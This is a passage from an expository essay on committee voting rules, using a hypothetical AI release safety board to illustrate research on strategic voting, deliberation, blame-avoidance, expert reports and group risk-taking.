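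On the example board, the best pattern has members using different voting strategies. Under the 3-of-5 rule, one member always votes to hold and the other four vote by signal, so a release needs three clean signals out of four. This lowers the total cost from 68 to 61. Under unanimity, two members always vote to release and the other three vote by signal, for a total of 63. No member can then improve the result alone. But the board would have to agree in advance on who ignores her evidence, and if it could do that, it could more easily change the threshold to four, where the total is 50.

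In *On Optimal Voting Rules with Homogeneous Preferences*, Costinot and Kartik (2009) found, like Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich, that the best voting rule is the same however many members vote strategically. They showed that this also holds when members' signals are correlated, when members differ in expertise, and when members reason only a few steps ahead about what others will do. Under the best rule, voting by signal already gives the decision that everyone would choose if all the evidence were public, so a strategic member has no reason to vote differently. Under any other rule, no pattern of votes always gives that decision. The result allows for rules that give some members more weight than others, and it assumes that members find the best equilibrium.

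Members can disagree somewhat about the stakes and still vote by their signals. *Committee decisions* shows that voting by signal is an equilibrium under the best rule if members' preferences and beliefs are close enough. On the example board, members who put the cost ratio at 10, 25 and 50 would all follow their signals under the 4-of-5 rule.

A member with a ratio of 5, however, would vote to release even after an alarm, and her colleagues would have to discount her vote. A colleague with a clean signal would now decide the outcome only if the four members who vote by signal had three clean signals and one alarm between them, which implies a 4.4% chance of danger. If that colleague had a ratio of 25, she would accept at most 3.8%, so she would start voting to hold whatever she saw. The board would then lose the evidence of both members.

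### Members more lenient than the rule-maker

All of this assumes that whoever sets the threshold views the stakes about the same way the members do. A regulator or a company's founders may want more caution than the board members. Requiring more votes is the natural response, but strategic voting can defeat it.

Suppose the rule-maker's cost ratio is 20 and every member's is 3. When release takes three of five votes, members vote by signal, because that rule suits a cost ratio of 3. The rule-maker then raises the threshold to four. An alarmed member's vote now decides the outcome only when exactly three of the other four vote to release. If the others vote by signal, that means three clean signals, two alarms including her own, and a 9.7% chance of danger. This is below her 25% cutoff, so she wants release. In the symmetric equilibrium, alarmed members vote to release about 27% of the time.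 The board then releases 17.3% of dangerous systems and holds 30.2% of safe ones, compared with 16.3% for both under the lower threshold. At the rule-maker's cost ratio, the total cost rises from 78 to 94, while holding everything would have cost only 80.

In *Optimal Decision Mechanisms for Committees: Acquitting the Guilty*, Kattwinkel and Winter (2026) ask what a rule-maker should do about this. They prove that a vote can do as well as any other procedure, including consulting members one by one. If the members would act on fewer favourable signals than the rule-maker would, no procedure gives the rule-maker the ideal decision every time. Under the best available rule, the group then goes ahead only if the number of votes in favour falls between a lower and an upper cutoff.

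The upper cutoff, which blocks a decision that gets too many votes in favour, gives members a reason to vote honestly. Under an ordinary threshold, a lenient member with an unfavourable signal loses nothing by voting in favour, because an extra vote can only help the side she prefers. With an upper cutoff, her false vote might be the one that blocks the decision. In Kattwinkel and Winter's example of nine members, the members would go ahead with at least three favourable signals, but the rule-maker would require at least five. The rule-maker can raise the threshold from three votes to four by also refusing at nine, and then to five by also refusing at eight. Refusing at nine votes blocks a decision that the evidence supports, but nine favourable signals are rare. Kattwinkel and Winter note that ancient Jewish law had a similar rule, under which a court had to acquit a defendant in a death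 penalty case if it unanimously found him guilty.

On the example board, the best rule for the rule-maker is to release on exactly four votes, draw lots on exactly three with an 11% chance of release, and hold on fewer than three or on all five. Members would then vote according to their signals, and the total loss would be 65.7, much lower than 78 or 94. A less strange rule does nearly as well. If the board releases on four or five votes and draws lots on three with a 58% chance of release, members still vote according to their signals, and the loss is 66.5. Holding the systems that every member thinks safe therefore reduces the loss by less than one wrong hold per 100 systems.

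Kattwinkel and Winter prove that the upper cutoff becomes necessary when the rule-maker is strict enough, so the gain may be larger in other cases. But members who talk beforehand can get around the rule by arranging for one of them to vote against whenever all five favour release. The rule also assumes that signals have only two values, so it would block a release even if every member had overwhelming evidence of safety, and a safety board would struggle to explain that decision. Still, the proof does show that an ordinary threshold is not always the best rule, and that a stricter threshold is a poor way to control members who are less cautious than the rule-maker.

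### Whether people reason this way

The main objection to the theory is that real members may never think about pivotal votes. *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey, 2000) tested the theory with groups of three and six under majority rule and unanimity. The experimenters chose one of two jars, mostly red or mostly blue, with equal probability. Each subject privately drew a ball that matched the jar's main colour 70% of the time, the same accuracy as on the example board. The group then voted on which jar it was, and everyone earned more if the group was right. Choosing the red jar stood for conviction, which required every vote under unanimity.

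Under unanimity, about 36% of subjects who drew a blue ball voted against that signal, for red, in groups of three, and about 48% did so in groups of six. The equilibrium predictions were 31% and 65%. Far fewer subjects voted against their signal under majority rule, where in theory they have less reason to. Subjects therefore responded to the voting rule and the group size in the direction the theory predicts, though their response to group size was weaker than predicted.

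In theory, groups of three voting under unanimity should wrongly convict 14% of the time and groups of six 19%, but in the experiment the rates were about 19% and 3%. Groups of six also wrongly convicted less often under unanimity than under majority rule, the reverse of what the theory predicts. The rate for groups of six was low mostly because a wrong unanimous conviction needs six wrong votes, so a modest change in how people vote has a large effect. If 48% of subjects with a blue ball vote for red, instead of 65%, the rate of wrong convictions falls from 19% to at most 6.5%, and it falls further because some subjects with a red ball voted for blue.

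These results count against the warning that requiring unanimity puts innocent defendants at risk, at least in groups of six. They do not help a board that wants to avoid wrong holds, because under that rule a single mistaken vote to hold blocks a safe release.

In some sessions the subjects first cast a straw vote, which did not count, and saw the totals before the real vote. Most of them revealed their signals in the straw vote, and the final votes largely followed the group's combined evidence. Members who know the others' signals have much less need to guess what it would imply if their own vote were pivotal. Discussion before a vote can also reduce this guesswork, though it has its own problems.

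A person who votes against their own signal has not necessarily considered when their vote would be decisive. Subjects in a jury experiment must also guess how the others will behave, and may not want to block a decision. Esponda and Vespa (2014), in *Hypothetical Thinking and Information Extraction in the Laboratory*, removed the guesswork by putting one subject in a group with two computers. The group had to name the colour of a ball, red or blue. The subject knew that both computers would vote red if the ball was red, and that each might vote either way if it was blue. The subject's vote mattered only when the computers split, which meant the ball was blue, so the right vote was always blue. Someone who ignored this would vote for whichever colour was more likely at the start.

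Between 50% and 80% of subjects did not behave optimally, depending on how much feedback they got. Esponda and Vespa (2012) reported in *Hypothetical Thinking and Information Extraction*, the working paper for the same study, that experience and hints about pivotal votes did not remove the mistake. In another version, subjects saw the computers' votes before voting. Subjects mostly had trouble drawing conclusions from votes they had to imagine, not from votes they could see.

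*Contingent Belief Updating* (Aina, Amelio and Brütt, 2023) also found that people revise their beliefs less accurately when they have to imagine receiving information than when they actually receive it. *Sequential Cursed Equilibrium* (2022) builds this mistake into a formal theory. It predicts naive voting when everyone votes at once and strategic voting when people can see the earlier votes, whereas the standard theory predicts no difference in this experiment.

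When board members share the rule-maker's aims, the objection makes little difference to the choice of threshold, because the best threshold is the same whether or not members reason from the pivotal vote. The objection matters a great deal when members are more lenient than the rule-maker. In the earlier example, the members have a ratio of 3 and the rule-maker has a ratio of 20. If nobody reasons from the pivotal vote, raising the threshold from three votes to four lowers the total cost from 78 to 50. If everybody does, the total cost rises to 94.

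Requiring a fourth vote can backfire even if only some members are strategic. Strategic members can expect their naive colleagues to follow their own signals, so they vote to release more often to compensate. Once about 27% of members are strategic and know roughly how common that is, the result is as bad as if all were. At 20%, the cost is 76. Esponda and Vespa's figures would put the share of strategic members between 20% and 50%. If that carried over from the laboratory to a real board, requiring a fourth vote would barely reduce the rule-maker's cost at best, and at worst would raise it by the equivalent of 16 wrong holds per 100 systems.

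## Discussion and responsibility in the group

Most boards talk before they vote, and if members report honestly and believe each other, nobody has to guess what the others know. Suppose all five members of the example board have a cost ratio of 20 and share their signals. Everyone then wants to release if at least four signals are clean and to hold otherwise. The vote is always unanimous, so the number of votes required makes no difference. The total cost over 100 systems is 50 under any rule, which is lower than the cost of strategic voting without discussion under either the 3-of-5 rule or unanimity.

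Coughlan's *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (2000) answers Feddersen and Pesendorfer's warning about unanimous juries by adding a straw poll before the binding vote. In his model, honest reporting and honest voting are then an equilibrium even under unanimity, provided the jurors' preferences are close enough that any two who had seen all the evidence would always want the same verdict.

Members with cost ratios of 10, 25 and 50 meet this condition on the example board. It fails if four members have a ratio of 20 and the fifth has a ratio of 5, because she would release on three clean signals and the others only on four. If she has seen an alarm, her report can change the decision only when exactly three of her colleagues' four signals are clean. They would then count three clean signals and hold if she told the truth, but count four and release if she said "clean". The true chance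 of danger is 9.7%, below her cutoff of 16.7%, so she does better by lying.

Colleagues who know her leaning will expect this and ignore what she says. They then decide using only their own four signals, and the total cost rises from 50 to 61. A different threshold would not make her honest, because her reason to lie is that she and her colleagues disagree about the stakes.

### Candour under a veto

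In Coughlan's model, jurors know each other's leanings. Austen-Smith and Feddersen (2005), in *Deliberation, Preference Uncertainty and Voting Rules*, studied the case where they do not. Their example is a jury of three, but it applies equally well to a board of three judging a system that is as likely to be dangerous as safe. A cautious member wants to release the system only if all three signals are clean, and a lenient member wants to release it if at least one is. Each member knows her own type but not her colleagues'.

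Consider a lenient member who has seen an alarm and is tempted to report a clean signal. Under majority rule, the lie changes the outcome in two situations:

- Both colleagues are cautious and have clean signals. The lie persuades them to release, which is what she wants.
- Both colleagues are lenient and have seen alarms. The lie persuades them to release a system that set off all three alarms. She does not want that, and they outvote her.

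She has to weigh one against the other. By Austen-Smith and Feddersen's formula, if signals are right 70% of the time, she is honest as long as each colleague has at most a 57% chance of being cautious. A cautious member with a clean signal is tempted the other way, and is honest if that chance is at least 43%. Everyone therefore tells the truth when the chance is between 43% and 57%. If signals are right 90% of the time, the range widens to between 26% and 74%, because a member with good evidence expects her colleagues to have seen the same thing.

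When a release requires a unanimous vote, a member who has seen an alarm can report "clean" without risk and see whether her colleagues agree. If they turn out to have seen alarms too, she can still block the release with her own vote. A veto meant to protect the board against ignored warnings therefore makes her more willing to conceal one.

Austen-Smith and Feddersen prove that, under unanimity, members can all be fully honest in debate only if it is certain that they would never disagree once they had all the evidence. Whenever unanimity allows full honesty, so does every other voting threshold. The two authors also conclude that requiring members to declare their leanings before the discussion may make it less honest, because uncertainty about leanings keeps members honest under majority rule.

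The argument depends on members being able to say anything without being checked, which economists call cheap talk. But a safety board can ask to see the test log. If everyone knows that a member ran a test, and she cannot fake a clean result, they can infer a bad result from her silence. This works less well when she might honestly have found nothing. The theorem also covers only full honesty, not how much members would hide under each rule. Odora, in *Deliberation and Voting*, finds that when voters' interests partly conflict, truthful talk is not an equilibrium under any rule once the electorate is large enough.

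### What free talk does to the threshold

Gerardi and Yariv (2006) prove in *Deliberative Voting* that if members can talk for as long as they like and in any way they like, every threshold except the two extremes makes the same set of outcomes possible. On a board of five, the 2-of-5, 3-of-5 and 4-of-5 rules therefore allow the same outcomes. Requiring unanimity, whether for release or for hold, never allows additional outcomes and sometimes allows fewer.

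If members can reach an outcome under a 2-, 3- or 4-of-5 rule, they can also reach it under the other two by settling the decision in discussion and then all voting for it. No single member can change a 5–0 vote under any of these rules, so nobody gains by voting differently. Members' reports in the discussion also affect the decision in the same way under each rule, so their incentives to be honest are the same. Under unanimity, one member can change the result by voting differently, so some agreements no longer hold.

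Gerardi and Yariv give an example with four jurors, each with a signal that is right 75% of the time. Two of the jurors are stricter than the others. If conviction takes two votes, there is an equilibrium in which three jurors follow their signals and the fourth, a strict one, always votes to acquit. The jury then convicts when at least two of the three have signals of guilt. If conviction takes three votes, the same result would require the fourth juror always to vote to convict. She will not do so when her own signal points to innocence, because when her vote matters the evidence is split two against two and she puts the chance of guilt at only 50%. The jury therefore cannot reach this outcome under the three-vote rule unless the jurors can talk.

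Gerardi and Yariv show that the result holds even if members never vote for something they dislike just because their vote can't change it, as long as no member wants the same decision whatever the evidence. A serious limit is that the theorem describes only which outcomes are possible under each rule. A board ends up with one of them, and the threshold may still affect which. A higher threshold could, for example, change how much agreement members think is enough to stop talking.

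Experiments suggest that this effect is small. Goeree and Yariv (2011), in *An Experimental Study of Collective Deliberation*, compared simple majority, a two-thirds majority and unanimity in groups whose members' interests ranged from identical to conflicting. Some groups voted in silence, and others could first exchange messages by computer chat. Among the silent groups, the rules led to significantly different outcomes, in the directions theory predicts. Chat greatly reduced the differences and improved decisions under every rule. Subjects typically shared their signals and then agreed how to vote, much as in Gerardi and Yariv's proof.

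In theory, group members with conflicting interests should mislead each other, yet Goeree and Yariv found that conflict made no significant difference to how often subjects told the truth. This weakens the argument that a unanimity rule discourages candour, at least among strangers playing for small sums. A member who stands to lose a product, a budget or a job may be less honest.

### Answering for one's own vote

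So far we have assumed that members care only about what the board decides, but real members also care about how they themselves voted. For example, an expert who advises the US Food and Drug Administration may fear blame for voting to approve a drug that turns out to have severe side effects. In *The Value of Consensus*, Breitmoser and Valasek (2017) show that such personal stakes can make majority rule worse than unanimity, even when members discuss the decision first and all want the board to get it right.

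In an experiment in Berlin, 186 people played 50 rounds in changing groups of three. In each round the true colour was red or blue with equal probability, and each subject had a private signal that was right 60% of the time. Subjects sent each other a one-word message, "red" or "blue", and then voted. In one version everyone earned 40 points if the group chose the true colour, and anyone who voted red earned another 10 points whatever the outcome. In another version the amounts were 35 and 15. Some groups decided by majority. The others needed a consensus, with all three voting the same way, and had three attempts to reach it. If all three attempts failed, everyone's vote counted as red.

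With three blue signals, the chance that blue is right is 77%. Choosing blue instead of red then adds about 22 points to each member's expected share of the group prize, well above the bonus of 10. With two blue signals and one red, it adds only 8 points, less than the bonus. A group that maximizes its members' earnings should therefore choose blue only when all three signals are blue.

Under majority rule, however, blue needs only two votes. Each member would like the other two to vote blue while she votes red and keeps the bonus, but if all three try this, red wins. For the same reason, a member who plans to vote red whatever happens may say "blue" so that the others are more likely to give up their bonuses. Under consensus, the group cannot choose blue unless everyone gives up the bonus, so she would gain nothing by misleading the others.

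| Bonus for voting red | Rule | Honest message after a red signal | Group chose blue when all signals were blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | Majority | 90% | 61% |
| 10 points | Consensus | 96% | 83% |
| 15 points | Majority | 79% | 60% |
| 15 points | Consensus | 94% | 83% |

Subjects were honest after a blue signal 84% to 87% of the time under both majority rule and consensus. The two rules did about equally well when red was the better choice. Breitmoser and Valasek estimate that 20% to 26% of subjects under majority rule followed the free-riding strategy of saying "blue" and voting red, and that almost nobody did under consensus.

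This seems to contradict Goeree and Yariv, who found that chat made the voting rules nearly equivalent. The results differ mainly because the groups faced different kinds of conflict. Goeree and Yariv's subjects disagreed about what the group should decide, and a lie could benefit a subject only if it changed that decision. Breitmoser and Valasek's subjects agreed about the decision, but each could leave the others to bear its cost. Sharing evidence does not remove that temptation. If everyone reports a blue signal, each member learns that the others will probably vote blue and do not need her vote. The form of communication may also matter, since subjects in a chat can make a plan as well as exchange evidence.

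Even so, people were more public-spirited than the theory predicts. In theory, majority groups with the larger bonus would have ignored the messages and always chosen red, but they chose blue 60% of the time when all three signals were blue. Breitmoser and Valasek (2023) analysed the same experiment further in *Why Do Committees Work?* and found that subjects read too much into each piece of evidence and greatly overestimated how often their own vote would be decisive. Both mistakes made them behave more honestly.

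If members of a safety board fear blame for approving something dangerous, they benefit personally from voting to hold. Under a 3-of-5 rule, some will want a safe system released but also want to be on record as opposing it. Requiring all five votes for release removes that option, because any vote against release blocks it.

In a company that wants to launch, board members may have a personal incentive to vote for release, because objecting makes them unpopular. Requiring all five members to vote for release does not help in that case, because one objection is enough to hold the system, so each worried member can vote for release and hope that somebody else objects. To spread responsibility evenly, the board would have to require everyone to sign the decision, whether it is to release or to hold, and it would need a default for when they cannot agree. A secret ballot deals with blame and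 unpopularity more directly, but it does not deal with guilt, and it makes it harder for outsiders to judge the members.

### Evidence that everyone has seen

Discussion can also lead a board to put too much weight on one shared source. A safety board usually receives a report from an evaluation team, and the report may well be better evidence than anything a single member has found. But it may still be worse than the members' combined knowledge.

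Kawamura and Vlaseros (2015), in *Expert Information and Majority Decisions*, studied groups of 7 and 15 that decided by simple majority without talking. Each subject had a private signal that was right 65% of the time. In some groups, everyone also saw a public signal, representing an expert's opinion, that was right 70% of the time. If everyone voted according to their private signals, a group of 7 would be right 80% of the time and a group of 15 89% of the time, both better than the expert.

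A single member still has a reason to follow the expert. If her colleagues vote by their private signals, her vote matters only when they are evenly split. An even split favors neither option, and the expert is more reliable than she is. But if every member reasons this way, the group adopts the expert's opinion. This outcome is also stable because no single vote can change it. In the best equilibrium, one member always follows the expert and the rest follow their own signals.

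The subjects played 60 rounds and did not come close to this. When the two signals disagreed, they voted for their own signal only 35% of the time in groups of 7 and 32% in groups of 15. The larger groups' decisions matched the expert's opinion every time, and the smaller groups' did so 98% of the time. Subjects were more likely to follow the expert if the expert had been right the last time the signals disagreed. There was no clear sign that they learned to do better.

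| Group size | Right without the expert | Right with the expert |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 70.0% | 73.9% |
| 15 | 82.8% | 67.8% |

In groups of 15, the expert's opinion lowered accuracy by 15 percentage points. The difference in groups of 7 was not statistically significant, partly because subjects without an expert voted against their own signals about 15% of the time and so did worse than they should have. Kawamura and Vlaseros deliberately made the expert only slightly more accurate than each member, so blindly following the expert makes the group less accurate, whereas following an excellent expert would be right.

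Their formula for how many members should follow the expert is

ln(*q* / (1 − *q*)) / ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), rounded down,

where *q* is the expert's accuracy and *p* is each member's. Suppose the example board decides by simple majority and also has a report that is right 80% of the time. The formula gives 1.6, so the report should count for one vote. If one member follows the report and four follow their signals, the board is right 86.3% of the time. If nobody sees the report it is right 83.7% of the time, and if everybody follows it, 80%.

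Kawamura and Vlaseros suggest showing the expert's opinion to only as many members as should follow it, or giving members different roles. Many boards would find it odd to keep a safety report from most of their members. These boards could instead have members write down their own findings before the report circulates, so that the evidence is on record whatever happens in the vote.

### Harm that nobody decides

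When all members vote the same way, each of them can think that the result would have been the same without her. The economists Armin Falk, Thomas Neuber and Nora Szech tested whether this makes people more willing to do harm, in *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes* (2020). Subjects could take money and have a mouse killed, or refuse the money and save it. In one condition, each person decided alone about one mouse. In another, groups of eight decided at the same time, and all eight mice died if at least one person agreed to the killing. A significantly larger share of people agreed in the groups. The same pattern appeared when the harm was to a charity, and it grew stronger when subjects repeated the experiment. People's beliefs about whether their own choice would matter were a main reason for the effect.

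The excuse is a good one under that rule. If each of the other seven people is as likely to agree as to refuse, the chance that all seven refuse is 1 in 128, so a refusal will almost certainly save nothing. As with the unilateralist's curse, the rule also causes much of the harm even if attitudes don't change. If half of all people would agree when alone, a group of eight would almost always include at least one of them. The change in individual choices, rather than the number of mice killed, is therefore the clearest evidence of diffusion.

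Few boards let one member release a system alone, and under majority rule the excuse that one vote would not have changed the outcome is weaker than it may seem. On the example board, if members vote by their own signals under the 3-of-5 rule, 81% of wrong releases pass by exactly three votes to two, so any one of the three could have prevented the release by changing her vote. If the members instead discuss the decision first and then all vote together, the vote is 5–0, and no member could have prevented the release by changing only her own vote. She could still have prevented it by speaking up during the discussion, but the minutes may not show that.

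Unequal influence may make matters worse. *Costly Voting in Weighted Committees* (Maaser and Stratmann) models a committee whose members bear a moral cost for voting for an immoral option. The more influential members tend to vote for it, and the less influential ones avoid the cost by leaving it to them. In the model, a committee is more likely to choose the immoral option when power is concentrated. This would apply to a safety board whose members gain from a release they think is wrong, for example because they hold shares in the company. It would not apply where members are only unsure about the danger, since the problem is then one of evidence.

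### The rule on paper and the rule in practice

A board may not use the voting threshold in its written rules. Central banks offer a good test of this because their committees regularly decide on interest rates, publish the results, and follow different formal procedures. For example, the Bank of England's committee takes a majority vote, while the Bank of Canada's governing council decides by consensus.

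The economists Alessandro Riboni and Francisco Ruge-Murcia compared four models of committees that set interest rates in *Monetary Policy by Committee* (2010). In the simple majority model, the committee adopts the rate preferred by the median member, who is in the middle when members are ordered by preferred rate. In the consensus model, any change in the rate needs a supermajority. In the other two, the chair either chooses the proposal on which the others vote or decides alone. Riboni and Ruge-Murcia fitted each model to the decisions of the Bank of Canada, the Bank of England, the European Central Bank, the Swedish Riksbank and the US Federal Reserve. The consensus model fitted best for all five.

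This evidence is indirect because it comes from the pattern of rates, not from watching the meetings. A committee may look as if it needs a supermajority because members persuade each other, dislike open splits, or think that waiting for the next meeting does little harm. But the evidence is consistent with Goeree and Yariv's chats, where groups under every voting rule tended to agree before they voted. Gerardi and Yariv also describe an experiment by Alan Blinder and John Morgan in which groups solved a statistical puzzle and a monetary policy problem. Groups that needed unanimity did not take significantly longer to decide than groups that needed a majority.

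If safety boards behave like central banks, a board with a 3-of-5 rule may wait for four or five votes before it changes anything. This would make it more cautious about approving a new system than its written rule requires, so a founder who raises the threshold to four may change little. It would also delay the withdrawal of a system already in use.

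## Combining members who differ in their tolerance of risk

Suppose the five members of a board agree on every fact about a new system and must decide what percentage of customers will get it in the first year. A larger release earns more but exposes more people to harm if something goes wrong. The members want 10, 20, 40, 60 and 90 percent, and each likes a level less the further it is from their own choice, in either direction. Economists call such preferences single-peaked.

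Under simple majority, the board chooses 40, the level the median member wants. The members who want 40, 60 and 90 prefer it to any lower level, and those who want 10, 20 and 40 prefer it to any higher one.

Under unanimity, the most cautious member sets the limit. If the board starts from zero and raises the limit in small steps, each needing everyone's consent, it stops at 10, the lowest of the members' preferred levels. Under a 4-of-5 rule it stops at 20, the second lowest. In general, if each increase needs *k* votes, the board stops at the *k*-th highest preferred level.

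The default matters here as it does in a yes-or-no vote. Suppose 90% of customers already have the system and any cut needs four votes. Four members will vote to cut exposure to 60%, but only three want to go lower, so it stays at 60%. If a cut needs all five votes, exposure stays at 90%.

The median rule gives members no reason to exaggerate. If the board took the average of the five figures, it would choose 44, and the member who wants 60 could raise that to 52 by asking for 100. Under the median rule, asking for 100 changes nothing, and asking for less than 40 moves the result further from 60. But the median does not reflect how strongly the members above and below it feel. If the member who wants 10 came to think that any release would be a disaster, the board would still choose 40.

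The median and minimum rules also fit Hayashi's result that a group with a sensible attitude to risk must adopt the attitude of one of its members. Under the median rule, the group adopts the attitude of the middle member, and under the minimum rule, that of the most cautious.

Single-peaked preferences are a natural assumption when gains and losses both grow in proportion to exposure. They are less natural for something that spreads by itself, which might escape from 10% of customers almost as easily as from 90%. A worried member may then want no release but prefer 90% to 10%, because the larger release brings in more money. With such preferences, majority votes can cycle, and the order of the votes can decide the outcome.

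### The 101 Club

Even with single-peaked preferences, the median option can lose a majority vote to a gamble. A board could gamble by drawing lots or by handing the decision to an outside reviewer whose opinion nobody can predict. *Majority Rule with Lotteries on Alternatives* (Zeckhauser, 1969) analyzes majority rule when members can vote for such lotteries.

In his example, a club with 101 members must choose one form of entertainment for everybody. Fifty members love football, fifty love ballet and one loves musical comedy. The football and ballet fans each like the musical only slightly more than the other group's favorite. The musical still beats football or ballet by 51 votes to 50, because its one fan is joined by the fifty who love the option not on the ballot. But a 50–50 lottery between football and ballet would beat the musical by 100 votes to 1.

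The club cannot solve the problem by adopting the lottery. Anyone who prefers football to ballet also prefers football for certain to any lottery between the two. If the lover of musicals prefers football to ballet, football beats the lottery by 51 to 50. But the musical beats football and the lottery beats the musical, so each of these three options loses to another.

Zeckhauser proved that, ties aside, no lottery can beat every alternative. A lottery between two options loses to whichever of them would win a direct vote. A lottery over three options amounts to a lottery between one of them and a smaller lottery over the other two. A majority would prefer to replace the smaller lottery with the winner of those two, so the three-way lottery also loses.

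He also worked out when no lottery over the options can win a majority against the middle option. Suppose three members are choosing between hold, a limited trial and a full release. One prefers them in that order, one prefers them in the reverse order, and the third likes the trial best. Each member gives 100 points to their favourite option and 0 to their least favourite. A member who gives the trial 60 points finds it as good as a 60% chance of their favourite and a 40% chance of their least favourite. No lottery can beat the trial if the first two members' points for it add up to more than 100.

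If the cautious member gives the trial 70 points, she prefers it to any lottery with less than a 70% chance of holding. If the member who wants a full release gives it 60, he prefers it to any lottery with less than a 60% chance of release. No lottery can give both a 70% chance of holding and a 60% chance of release, because they add up to 130%. If the two members gave the trial 40 and 20 points instead, both would vote for any lottery with a chance of holding between 40% and 80%.

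The problem does not arise when members are averse enough to risk. Suppose the options lie on a scale and the trial is 30% of the way from hold to full release. If the member who wants a full release dislikes gambling, he values the trial at 30 points or more, because he likes a sure step of 30% at least as much as a 30% chance of full release. By the same reasoning, the cautious member values it at 70 or more. The total is at least 100, and more if either of them strictly dislikes gambling.

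The same argument applies to the exposure level of 40 on the board of five. If all five members dislike gambling over exposure, each prefers a lottery's average level for certain to the lottery itself. A majority likes 40 at least as much as that average, so the same majority prefers 40 to the lottery.

Zeckhauser warned against overinterpreting the link with risk aversion, because the options need not have natural distances between them. The relevant condition is that the people at the extremes fear their worst outcome more than they hope for their best. On a larger board, not all of them need to feel this way. He put the condition in verse: "We can avoid this dreaded curse / With voters mostly risk averse."

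A safety board could face the same problem as the 101 Club when a hazard can spread by itself. A cautious member may think a limited trial is almost as dangerous as a full release and give it 10 points out of 100. A member who wants a full release may think the trial earns too little to justify the trouble and give it 20. Both would then prefer a coin toss between a full release and no release to the compromise. Their agreement would not make the coin toss a good idea, since the people who would bear the harm have no vote.

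### Groups and their members

The median result assumes that people vote for the risk they would choose alone. In 1961 James Stoner, a master's student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, found evidence that they do not. He gave people a questionnaire about risky choices in 12 imaginary life situations, and groups chose more risk than their members had chosen separately. Most social psychologists had expected groups to favour compromise and caution. Later studies, including one by Stoner, also found groups that were more cautious than their members. Researchers now call a difference in either direction a choice shift.

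Some of these shifts may be arithmetic. Many studies compare the average group with the average individual, but a group that votes by majority follows its median member. On the board whose members want 10, 20, 40, 60 and 90, the average is 44 and the median is 40, so the board seems to have become more cautious although nobody has changed their mind. If the five wanted 10, 40, 60, 70 and 80, the average would be 52 and the median 60, and the board would seem to have become bolder.

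*Group versus individual decision-making* (Ambrus, Greiner and Pathak, 2009) tested this with groups of five, whose members chose between pairs of lotteries first alone and then together. The group's decision matched its median member's private choice in 96% of cases, whether or not the members could discuss it. Whenever more than 60% of individuals preferred one option, an even larger share of groups chose it. Majority voting alone would produce this pattern. If 70% of people prefer the safe option, 83.7% of randomly formed groups of five will have a majority for it. A later version of the study, *How individual preferences are aggregated in groups* (2015), reported that other members also influenced the decision, and that those close to the median had more influence than those further away.

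Majority voting can also make a group less consistent than most of its members. The standard example of inconsistency comes from the French economist Maurice Allais, who asked people to make two choices:

- 100 million francs for certain, or a gamble with an 89% chance of 100 million, a 10% chance of 500 million and a 1% chance of nothing.
- An 11% chance of 100 million, or a 10% chance of 500 million.

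Most people took the certain money in the first choice and the larger prize in the second. This combination violates expected utility theory, because the second pair of options is the first with an 89% chance of 100 million removed from both.

Suppose one of three board members always prefers the safer option, another always prefers the riskier one, and the third prefers the safer option in the first choice and the riskier one in the second, as most of Allais's subjects did. The first two members' votes cancel out, so the third member decides both outcomes. The board therefore switches too, even though two of its three members are consistent.

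*Group decision rules and group rationality under risk* (Baillon, Bleichrodt and colleagues, 2016) reports an experiment with 156 students in Rotterdam. Each student made choices alone, then in a group of three under majority rule or unanimity, then alone again. A control group always chose alone. In one version of Allais's problem, 38.9% of the private choices by students in the majority groups were inconsistent with expected utility theory, compared with 56.2% of the groups' choices. Under unanimity, the share rose from 45.0% to 58.9%. Majority votes simulated from the students' earlier private choices did not differ significantly from the groups' actual decisions, so discussion had little to do with the increase under majority rule. When the students chose alone again, they mostly returned to their earlier patterns.

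Discussion helped a great deal in another task, which had a right answer. One lottery was better than the other at every point, but the researchers' display hid this. Simulated majority votes would have chosen the better lottery 41.9% of the time for students in the majority groups and 22.2% for those in the unanimity groups. After discussion, the groups chose it 63.8% and 48.9% of the time, respectively. Practice explains some of the gain, since the control group also improved. The rest came from the nearly 40% of groups in which someone pointed out why one lottery was better. Members of those groups still chose better when they chose alone again.

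On this evidence, a board should gain more from discussing whether a test was valid than from discussing how much risk is tolerable, because an argument about the test can be shown to be correct. Members can also correct each other's reasoning about probabilities, even if their values stay as far apart.

### Watching the others

People may change their choices just because they see what others choose. Viscusi, Phillips and Kroll separated this effect from that of the voting rule in *Risky Investment Decisions* (2011). They gave 144 students $5 each to spend on an imaginary lawsuit. Each dollar spent raised the chance of winning by 20 percentage points but reduced the payout, so the average return was highest at $2.50. The students decided once alone and once in a group of six, where they could see one another's amounts on a screen and revise their own for two minutes.

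In some groups, the fourth-highest amount became everyone's investment, which corresponds to majority rule. In others, the lowest amount did, which corresponds to unanimity. In the remaining groups, students saw each other's amounts but invested separately.

| What set a student's investment | Average amount chosen alone | Average amount chosen in view of the others |
|---|---|---|
| Fourth-highest amount in the group | $2.40 | $2.45 |
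| Lowest amount in the group | $2.20 | $2.07 |
| The student's own amount | $2.01 | $2.62 |

Only the increase in the last row was statistically significant. These students had no effect on each other's earnings, so sharing a decision cannot explain why they took more risk. Viscusi and colleagues think the students were unsure what they wanted in a complicated gamble and took the others' choices as a hint. The hint was probably useful, because $2.62 is close to the amount with the highest average return.

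The voting rules affected group decisions as theory predicts. In one majority group the final amounts were $0.20, $1.00, $1.50, $2.50, $4.00 and $4.00, so everyone invested $1.50. Under unanimity, everyone would have invested $0.20. Depending on the order of the tasks, the unanimity groups invested 22% or 34% less than their average member wanted.

The rules also changed how much students asked to invest, although they had no reason to ask for anything but the amount they preferred. Under majority rule, students who had invested the most when alone asked for less, and those who had invested the least asked for more. Under unanimity, the most cautious students raised their requests much less. A veto may therefore make its holder less willing to compromise, besides letting them block a decision.

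People also tend to agree when nothing forces them to. In *Risk Taking and Information Aggregation in Groups* (Bougheas, Nieboer and Sefton, 2014), groups of three chatted about an investment, then each member privately made a choice for the whole group. A computer picked one of the three choices at random, so nobody earned anything by agreeing. In most groups all three members still made the same choice, and they tended to stay with it when they later invested only for themselves. Members had also shared private evidence in the chat, which explains some of the agreement.

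### How groups settle disagreements

*How groups reach agreement in risky choices* (Zhang and Casari, 2009) examined what happens when members disagree but must decide unanimously. Groups of three students at Purdue University faced 15 choices between a certain 50 tokens and a gamble that paid 150 tokens, with the probability of winning rising from 0% to 70% across the choices. Each member first made a proposal. The group then chatted for two minutes and had three attempts to agree, and it earned nothing on any choice it failed to settle.

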